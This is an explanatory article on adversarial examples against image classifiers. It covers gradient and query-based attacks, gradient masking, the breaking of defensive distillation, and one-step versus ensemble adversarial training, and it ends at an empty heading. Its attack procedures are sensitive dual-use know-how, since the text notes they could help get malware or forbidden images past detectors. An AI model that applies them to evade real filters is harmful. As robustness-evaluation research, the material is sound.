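# How adversarial defences fare against black-box and universal attacks, and how obfuscated gradients mislead their evaluation

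## Adversarial examples, attacker access and kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual target is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. If an attacker changes the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to notice, the network may label it a dog, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013. The same weakness could help an attacker get malware past a detector or a forbidden picture past a content filter.

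An adversarial defence is any change to a model, its training or the processing around it that aims to keep the labels correct under such an attack. Researchers have proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, judged that few withstand attacks designed with them in mind, and that other researchers quickly show most defence papers to be wrong. Often the test was at fault, because the attack failed for reasons that had little to do with whether adversarial examples existed. To understand how that can happen, readers need to know what an attack computes, what information it needs and what a robustness figure measures.

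### Bounds, goals and robust accuracy

An image x has pixel values from 0 to 1 and a true label y. An altered copy x′ is an adversarial example if it is within a distance ε (epsilon) of x and the classifier gives it a label other than y.

Most of this literature measures the change to an image with one of two distances. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a bound of 0.031 lets the attacker move every value by up to about 8 of 255 intensity levels. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, and under it the attacker can trade one large change against many small ones. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 0.031 gives an l2 distance of about 1.7. Papers scale l2 differently, though. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense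 of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of defences accepted at that year's ICLR machine-learning conference, normalises it by the number of pixels, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the plain distance on CIFAR-10. A bound of 0.005 in the first therefore can't be compared directly with a bound of 1.0 in the second.

Neither norm matches human perception closely, and a real attacker need not respect either. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, and that a precise bound makes a claim of robustness testable. An attack refutes such a claim only if it stays within the bound, so an attack that needs an l2 distance of 3.0 does not refute a claim of robustness up to 1.5.

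An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack there can succeed just by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues calculate attack success rate using only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and still labels 500 of those correctly under attack. Its robust accuracy is 50%, and the attack success rate is 450 out of 950, or about 47%.

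Each such figure is measured against one attack. Evaluators want to know accuracy against the worst change inside the bound, but no attack reliably finds that change, so the measured figure is only an upper limit on the true one. Adding attacks can lower it if an image counts as correct only when it withstands all of them, as both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend. If one attack breaks 40 images out of 100 and another breaks a different 40, robust accuracy is 20%, although each attack alone would give 60%.

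### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial errors to the linear behaviour of models. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and picks a label from the sign of the total. For example, a classifier for 1,000-pixel images might give half the pixels a weight of +0.1 and the other half −0.1, and label an image "7" if the total is above zero and "3" if it is below. Suppose an image of a 7 scores +2.0, and an attacker may shift each pixel by at most 0.03, a little under 8 intensity levels. Lowering every pixel with a positive weight and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03 reduces the score by 3.0 to −1.0, so the classifier labels the image "3".

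The attacker can reduce the total most by lowering every pixel that has a positive weight and raising every pixel that has a negative one, assuming that no pixel starts at the edge of its range. Each change reduces the total by only 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, but a thousand of them reduce it by 3.0, from +2.0 to −1.0, and the label changes to "3". With only 100 pixels, the same procedure would reduce the total by 0.3 and the label would stay the same. In general, the total changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, while no pixel changes by more than ε, however large the image is.

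Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here, because the changes mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 with equal probability, the total typically shifts by about 0.003 × √1,000, or 0.095, roughly a twentieth of what the attacker needs. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still be defenceless against an attacker who chooses the direction of each pixel's change.

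The effect is just as strong on real images. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. That bound is large, but the digits come from the MNIST data set, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered images easily.

The toy calculation is weak because it holds the clean score at 2.0 while the number of pixels grows. If the evidence for "7" also accumulates over more pixels, the clean score rises in proportion and the attacker gains nothing from the larger image. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts similar objections, including a linear classifier that showed no adversarial phenomenon and a demonstration that the effect need not grow with dimension. It also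 describes a rival account, in which networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well on natural images but stop doing so once someone perturbs them. The linear argument is therefore best read as showing one way tiny changes can suffice. It does not prove that every high-dimensional classifier is vulnerable to them.

### Attack as optimisation

In a linear model, the weights give the attacker the best direction in which to change the input. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with weights θ gives the true label y of an input x a low probability. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. While training adjusts θ to lower the loss, an attacker adjusts x to raise it, using the gradient ∇ₓL, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.

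The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM finds exactly the change worked out by hand for the linear classifier above. On a deep network, it only approximates the best change, because it treats the loss as linear from x to the edge of the allowed region. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors never meant it as a strong test of robustness, and they advise against using it alone.

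Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the allowed region. For an l-infinity bound, Π resets any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. If ε is 8 intensity levels and α is 2, the attack can reach the edge of the region in four steps and use the remaining steps to correct individual pixels.

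Much of PGD's reputation comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better adversarial examples. The evidence comes from ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so it is little guide to models with gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them.

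The other main approach looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, and search for the constant that balances the two. Their penalty, the margin loss, compares the target label's score with the highest score among the other labels. If the target is "dog" and it scores 0.5 below "cat", the highest-scoring label, the penalty is 0.5. Once "dog" scores highest, the penalty is zero and only the size of the change is left to minimise.

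These scores are the logits, the raw outputs that the network's last step, the softmax, turns into probabilities. When a network is very confident, changing a pixel slightly hardly changes the probability, so a gradient computed through it almost vanishes. For a loss computed from the probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth around the clean image, against one half at the nearest adversarial example. They compared seven loss functions, and the quality of the examples found differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often.

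Because each attack misses different weaknesses, later evaluators combine several. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two PGD variants with different losses, a minimum-distance attack called FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients.

### What the attacker holds

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the model's weights to compute the gradient. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the weights and the defence, and a black-box attack is made without the weights. Black-box attackers differ a good deal in what they have access to. The following table adapts a classification from *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020).

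| Attack | Weights | Class scores | Top label | Training data | How it finds the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | not needed | Follows the gradient |
| Score-based | no | yes | yes | no | Estimates the gradient from scores, or tries changes and keeps those that help |
| Label-only | no | no | yes | no | Moves along the boundary between labels, shrinking the change |
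| Transfer with queries | no | no | yes | all or part | Attacks a substitute trained on labels that the target returned |
| Transfer without queries | no | no | no | all or part | Attacks a substitute trained on the original labels |

A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient by slightly raising and lowering each pixel value in turn and comparing the scores. This takes 6,144 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, so most methods sample random directions instead. A label-only attack, also called decision-based, usually starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, formulate this as minimising the distance to the original, subject to the label staying wrong. Transfer attacks rely on the fact that an adversarial example computed on one network often fools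 another trained for the same task.

Real attacks do not always fit neatly into one of these rows. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, also separates attackers who see scores for only the top few classes, grades the attacker's data by quality as well as quantity, and describes hybrids that use a substitute model to reduce the number of queries. Attackers who see the top few scores get everything a label-only attacker gets and more, yet Suya, Suri and colleagues could not build an attack for this setting that matched label-only attacks. Researchers had worked much harder on the label-only problem, so an attack's success reflects the effort behind it as well as the attacker's access.

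The kinds of access listed in the table affect only an attacker's chance of finding a misclassified image within the bound, not whether one exists. Dong and colleagues measured an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a bound of 8/255. Its accuracy was 0.0% against both an iterative white-box attack, essentially PGD without the random start, and a score-based attack called NES. When they ran the same iterative attack on a substitute model and transferred the results, accuracy was 70.3%. The network was no more robust in the transfer test. Its accuracy was higher because the substitute had been adversarially trained, and its adversarial examples happened to transfer badly.

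A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack, by querying a private copy of the model and ignoring the weights. True robustness to white-box attackers therefore implies robustness to black-box ones under the same bound, as Carlini and colleagues state, but the reverse does not hold. Mahmood and colleagues are referring to measured robustness when they warn that this principle does not always hold in adversarial machine learning. If a defence masks its gradients, PGD may fail where a query attack succeeds, and a paper that ran only gradient attacks will report too high a figure, because a white-box attacker could have run the query attack as well. One ensemble defence in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues kept 12.2% accuracy against the iterative white-box attack but only 2.4% against a score-based attack with far less information. Testing with both kinds of attack, as Mahmood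 and colleagues urge, is therefore good practice.

The vocabulary doesn't help. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) files query attacks under "gray-box" and keeps "black-box" for transfer attacks. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the training process but not the weights. Athalye and colleagues decline to define the words yet again and recommend a list of what is secret and what is not:

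- the model's architecture and its weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- the randomness at test time, either the values drawn or only their distribution;
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether a query returns logits or only the top label.

They argue that a credible threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything but the key is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Fresh randomness for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

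### Families of defence

Adversarial training works on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues gave the method the form that much later work follows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training, so at each step the trainer runs PGD against the current weights and then adjusts them to lower the loss on the images PGD produced. A low loss shows that no allowed perturbation does much harm only if the inner search finds the worst one. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Training this way also lowers accuracy on clean images. Dong and colleagues measured 87.3% for a model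 trained this way and 92.6% for an undefended network.

Input transformation leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the image before classification, for instance by JPEG compression or by reducing the number of brightness levels, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. If 256 levels are reduced to 8, a shift of 8 intensity steps disappears in about three-quarters of pixels but moves the rest by a whole level. Rounding also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which stops a plain gradient attack even if adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when, as here, it results from the defence's design.

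Purification has the same aim but uses a generative model, a network that has learned what clean images look like. Purification replaces each input with a nearby image that is more probable under that model, and the classifier labels the replacement.

Randomised defences make the model's computation unpredictable, for example by resizing or padding the image at random, adding noise, or switching off random units in the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may then be a poor guide to the next. Randomisation can particularly hinder attackers who query the model. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, one randomised defence kept 79.7% accuracy against NES, a query-based attack, and 23.5% against an iterative white-box attack at the same perturbation bound.

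An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, on the theory that one perturbation will not fool them all. This requires the models to make different mistakes, which is less likely given how easily adversarial examples transfer between models. Athalye and colleagues observe that a combination of several defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest component.

Detection defences try to reject altered images rather than label them correctly. The attacker must then fool the classifier and the detector at once. A detector that rejects inputs too readily will also reject clean ones, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold tightens.

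Output alteration changes what the model returns to a query, for instance by thresholding the class scores. Carlini and colleagues note that thresholding can stop attacks that need confidence values. Attacks that use only the top label are unaffected as long as that label stays the same, because the boundary between labels doesn't change.

Certified defences prove that no perturbation within a given bound changes the model's label for a given image. The proof holds against every attack within that bound, including ones not yet invented. But it covers only the images for which someone has computed it, and the bounds tend to be small. The certified CIFAR-10 model that Dong and colleagues tested aimed at a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual figure, and reached 66.3% accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that the estimated robustness of the best uncertified defences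 was often orders of magnitude greater than that of certified ones.

### The asymmetry of proof

Without a certificate, robustness can only be estimated, because the claim that a defence works covers every allowed perturbation and nobody can try them all. At a bound of 8 intensity levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidate images around a single photograph. Random sampling is inadequate even in much milder cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

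An attack replaces sampling with a directed search, which is far more efficient but can go wrong. A bad step size, too few iterations, an unsuitable loss or an uninformative gradient will make an attack fail, and the result looks the same as a successful defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A single adversarial example inside the stated bound shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, and an attack that finds them for most test images refutes the defence. Failed attacks, however many, cannot show that a defence is robust, and their value as evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break that particular defence.

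## Defensive distillation and one-step adversarial training

Two early defences scored very well in their first tests because training had unintentionally made their gradients useless to an attacker. Defensive distillation shrank the gradient almost to zero, while one-step adversarial training left it large but pointing in an unhelpful direction. Most of the adversarial examples still existed, and attackers found them by taking a better gradient from somewhere else or by using attacks that need no gradient.

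### Training at one temperature, deploying at another

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a small one to reproduce its probabilities. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture.

The method depends on a setting of the softmax called the temperature, T. For logits z, the softmax gives class i the probability

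p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

An ordinary network uses T = 1, and a higher temperature pulls the probabilities together. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the leading class gets 99.3% at T = 1 but only 51.2% at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher over the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
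3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set T to 1 and use the second network to classify.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to prevent overconfidence and give a smoother model. They also worked out how strongly each probability responds to a pixel x_j:

∂p_i/∂x_j = (p_i / T) · (∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l p_l · ∂z_l/∂x_j)

If the logits stay the same, this sensitivity shrinks as T rises. They supposed that training would encode the lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain when T was set back to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

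Their test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a lot. It ranks pixels by how much they raise the target label's output relative to those of the other labels, and it fails if changing 112 input values is not enough. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation.

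In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM, which changes every pixel a little. FGSM and JSMA both depend on the gradient, so anything that destroys the gradient stops both, and the FGSM result is therefore not independent confirmation that the defence works.

### Where the gradient went

The calculation wrongly assumes that the logits stay the same. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network can reach confident probabilities only by making its logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the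 logits enlarged.

Suppose an ordinary two-class network scores "cat" 5 above "dog". The probability of "dog" is then 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the "cat" logit has the same size, which is small but usable. A network trained at temperature T = 100 needs a gap of 500 to produce the same probabilities during training. When T is set back to 1 for testing, the probability of "dog" falls to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The commonly used 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The distilled network's logits respond about 100 times more strongly to each pixel, but 100 times 10⁻²¹⁷ still rounds to zero.

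The table sets this illustration, for four training temperatures, beside the JSMA success rates that Papernot and colleagues measured.

| Training temperature | Logit gap in the example | Probability of "dog" at T = 1 | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 25 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
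| 100 | 500 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The label depends only on which logit is largest, and multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change their order, so the boundary between "cat" and "dog" does not move. An attacker who divides the logits by 100 in a private copy of the network recovers the gradient, and any adversarial example for the copy also works on the deployed network.

### Attacking the logits

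Carlini and Wagner made this change to JSMA, with two smaller adjustments. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. These results show no sign of a benefit from distillation, but they do not establish that the distilled network is weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to it.

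They also found that JSMA, as first published, computed its gradient at the logits, where the gradient cannot vanish in this way. This version failed instead because it counts every logit change equally. It may reject a useful pixel because that pixel also raises an irrelevant label's logit from −40 to −20, although the label's probability is practically zero either way. Larger logits make these irrelevant changes larger. The distillation researchers told them, however, that their own tests on distilled networks had used the softmax output, where the gradient does vanish.

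In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with the margin loss, which bypasses the softmax. They built one attack for each of three distance measures, the l2 norm, the l-infinity norm and the number of changed pixels, and all three found targeted adversarial examples for every image they tried. They also broke the defence by transfer. They computed examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network as well.

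*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler gradient-sign attacks with a target label also get past distillation, so an attacker may not need a new loss. This is plausible because the loss for a target label with probability near 0 has a gradient of about −1 with respect to the target's logit, whereas the loss for the true label is flat when that label has probability 1. This gradient remains available as long as the software computes the logarithm from the logits and not from a probability that it has already rounded to zero.

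### Training a substitute on the target's own labels

All these attacks except the transfer test need the distilled network's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker needs only the labels the target returns, which can be used to train a substitute model for a transfer attack.

Collecting enough labelled images would normally be expensive, so the attacker generates most of them:

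1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each image.
3. Train the substitute on these labelled images.
4. For each image x, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave, and add the new image x + λ · sign(gradient) to the set, with λ = 0.1.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

Step 4 queries the target where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps the substitute trace the target's boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful. The set of queries doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. They cut this to 2,000 queries, with little loss in attack success, by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds.

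They tested the procedure on MNIST classifiers that three companies trained and hosted for them. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples computed on the substitute with a bound of 0.3, which is large, at about 77 of 255 intensity levels. The substitute was useful even though it labelled only 81.2% of clean digits correctly. With 800 queries and a simple linear substitute, the rates were 96.19% for Amazon's model and 88.94% for Google's, including the roughly 8% of clean digits that these models already got wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, objected that nobody had shown that the method scales beyond data sets such as MNIST, where images of the same class look much alike.

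Papernot and colleagues' more important test for defences was on a distilled network they trained themselves. FGSM failed when they applied it directly, with full access to the weights. When they computed the adversarial examples on a substitute instead, the attack worked against the distilled network at every distillation temperature they tried. Distillation had ruined the network's gradients but left its labels usable. The substitute learned from those labels alone, and because it was an ordinary network, its own gradients were intact.

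They used such results to identify a category of defence they called gradient masking. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, is a simple case. Its output is constant until it jumps to another label, so the gradient is zero, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version often fool the original.

Papernot and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in a network adversarially trained on FGSM examples with a bound of 0.15. At an attack bound of 0.3, FGSM examples fooled this network on 10.12% of images when computed on the network itself and on 38.54% when computed on a substitute. With a training bound of 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against larger perturbations prevents the black-box attack, but this did not hold on ImageNet.

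### Walking along the boundary

A label-only attacker can also do without a substitute. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, follows the usual label-only pattern of moving a misclassified image towards the original. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack, and for a targeted attack it is a real picture of the target class. Each attempt to move closer has up to three steps:

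1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same, and query the label.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the new position. Otherwise discard it and try another random direction.

If the current image is at a distance of 10 from the original and the inward step is 1%, a successful attempt reduces the distance to 9.9. The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. When the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the step. The inward steps also shrink near the original, and the attack ends when they approach zero.

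The Boundary Attack doesn't use logits or probabilities, so distillation can affect it only by moving the decision boundary. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. Its typical perturbation was about 8% larger than for an ordinary network on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. These percentages are converted from the squared distances that Brendel and colleagues report. The CIFAR-10 increase may reflect a small real benefit from distillation, but far less than the near-immunity seen in the first tests.

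On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 evaluations of the network and as many gradients. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier.

HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright introduced in 2019, needs far fewer queries because it uses the answers to many queries to choose each step. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the original and a misclassified image. It then tries a batch of small random changes around that point, weights each +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the weighted changes. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the misclassified region. The attack steps in that direction, then repeats the halving search between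 its new position and the original to find a closer boundary point. It therefore estimates a gradient from labels alone, at the boundary, where a saturated softmax cannot mask it.

### How one-step training spoils its own attack

Computing the attack is the slow part of adversarial training, so Alexey Kurakin and others used a single gradient step when training on ImageNet. Their variant of FGSM, Step-LL, moves the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The resulting Inception v3 network withstood one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Examples from iterative attacks rarely transferred between networks, so Kurakin and his colleagues expected the network to withstand black-box attackers too.

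Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why that was wrong. Training lowers the loss on the images the one-step attack produces, and it can do so in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no image within the bound has a high loss, or the loss surface may become so curved around each training image that a single step misses the high-loss images. The training loss is equally low in both cases.

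A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at x − ε to 5 at x + ε, except in a small ripple around x where the slope is reversed. FGSM uses the slope at x, so it steps in the wrong direction to x − ε, where the loss is 0.1. Training then treats this image as safe. A step from x + ε/2, outside the ripple, would go in the right direction and reach x + ε, where the loss is 5.

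Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the loss that Step-LL reached with the highest loss that an iterative attack found. Step-LL reached 19% of that maximum on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average (0.17 against 0.10), so a check for vanishing gradients would have missed it.

Transfer attacks revealed that one-step adversarial training had masked the network's gradients. At a perturbation bound of 16/256, the trained network had an error rate of 26.6% on Step-LL examples computed with its own weights, little more than its 22.0% on clean images. Step-LL examples from an undefended Inception v4 raised the error rate to 36.3%, even though they were made without using the trained network. Athalye and colleagues later listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones among five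 warning signs of masked gradients.

Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to withstand Step-LL images, those images should still have fooled other networks, so training had made the attack itself weaker.

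R+FGSM is a white-box attack designed to escape the curved region. It takes a random step of size α and spends the rest of the allowance on a gradient step from the new position:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

With α set to half of ε, R+Step-LL, the version that targets the least likely label, raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random start gave 58.3%, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. On the larger Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were slightly more effective, giving an error rate of 41.6% against 37.5% for R+Step-LL.

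Adding a random start to the training attack did not make the network robust to a multi-step attack in their MNIST experiment. A network trained on examples from this randomised attack, R+FGSM, kept more than 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against a 20-step PGD attack.

### Borrowing the attack from other networks

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes each batch's perturbations on either the network being trained or one of two or three pre-trained networks with fixed weights. Despite its name, the method produces a single network. That network can't weaken the perturbations from the pre-trained networks by curving its own loss surface, so it has to classify the perturbed inputs correctly.

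They tested the trained networks with five kinds of attack, transferred from three networks not used in training and from those three combined. The table shows the share of images misclassified, and its last column gives that share under the strongest transfer attack on each trained network.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
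| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced the errors from transfer attacks but slightly lowered clean accuracy. It also reduced masking. With three other networks, the white-box attack was again stronger than the transfer attacks, and the ratio that had fallen to 7% recovered to 18%. However, Tramèr and colleagues state that stronger white-box attacks, both iterative and R+Step-LL, produced error rates similar to those for one-step training, so the defence was credible only against attackers without access to the weights.

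In the first round of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, their ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first of 70 defences, with 95.3% average accuracy over the submitted attacks. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack. They also ranked defences by average accuracy, which can hide a serious weakness. Another team's defence won the final round with the same 95.3% average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, achieved by a team that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

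Tramèr and colleagues argued theoretically that robustness to the training attacks would carry over to future black-box attacks, provided these were not much stronger on average. Later attacks did not meet that condition. Iterative attacks had posed little threat because they transferred poorly, until Yinpeng Dong and others found ways to make them transfer better. One was to carry momentum from step to step, which makes the perturbation depend less on local irregularities of the source network. Another was to average the gradient over shifted copies of the image. By 2019 such attacks, computed on several undefended networks together, fooled ensemble-trained ImageNet networks on most images.

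### Robust networks as substitutes

The choice of substitute model matters as much as the choice of attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their training method reuses each batch four times and updates the perturbation and the weights from the same gradient computation, so it takes much less compute than full PGD training. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as substitutes and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 images with a momentum-based method at a bound of 16/255.

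Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the substitute was an ordinary network, but only 13.2% when it was adversarially trained too. The difference was smaller for ordinary targets, which kept 32.9% and 26.6% respectively. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, such as a bird's head and legs, so a perturbation aimed at those parts works on many networks. They compared maps showing which pixels influenced a few networks, and this comparison fits the explanation but does not test it.

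The training bound was only 2/255, an eighth of the attack bound. Most of these networks already fell below 13% accuracy under a white-box attack at 5/255, so the transfer test was far outside the range in which they could be called robust. Adversarially trained networks were also not always the better substitutes. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks made with the adversarially trained DenseNet121, and two other pairs from the same family showed the same pattern.

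The finding also conflicts with earlier ones. One-step training had made Inception v3 a worse source of transfer attacks, and in the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, examples computed on an adversarially trained substitute transferred badly. Damaged gradients could explain the one-step result. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain, but that experiment used a different data set, attack and bound. An evaluator therefore can't assume that either ordinary or adversarially trained substitutes are stronger and has to try both. Testing the adversarially trained targets of Awad and colleagues with ordinary substitutes alone would have given 48% accuracy under transfer attack, but a better choice of substitute reduced it to 13%.

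## Thermometer encoding and image transformations

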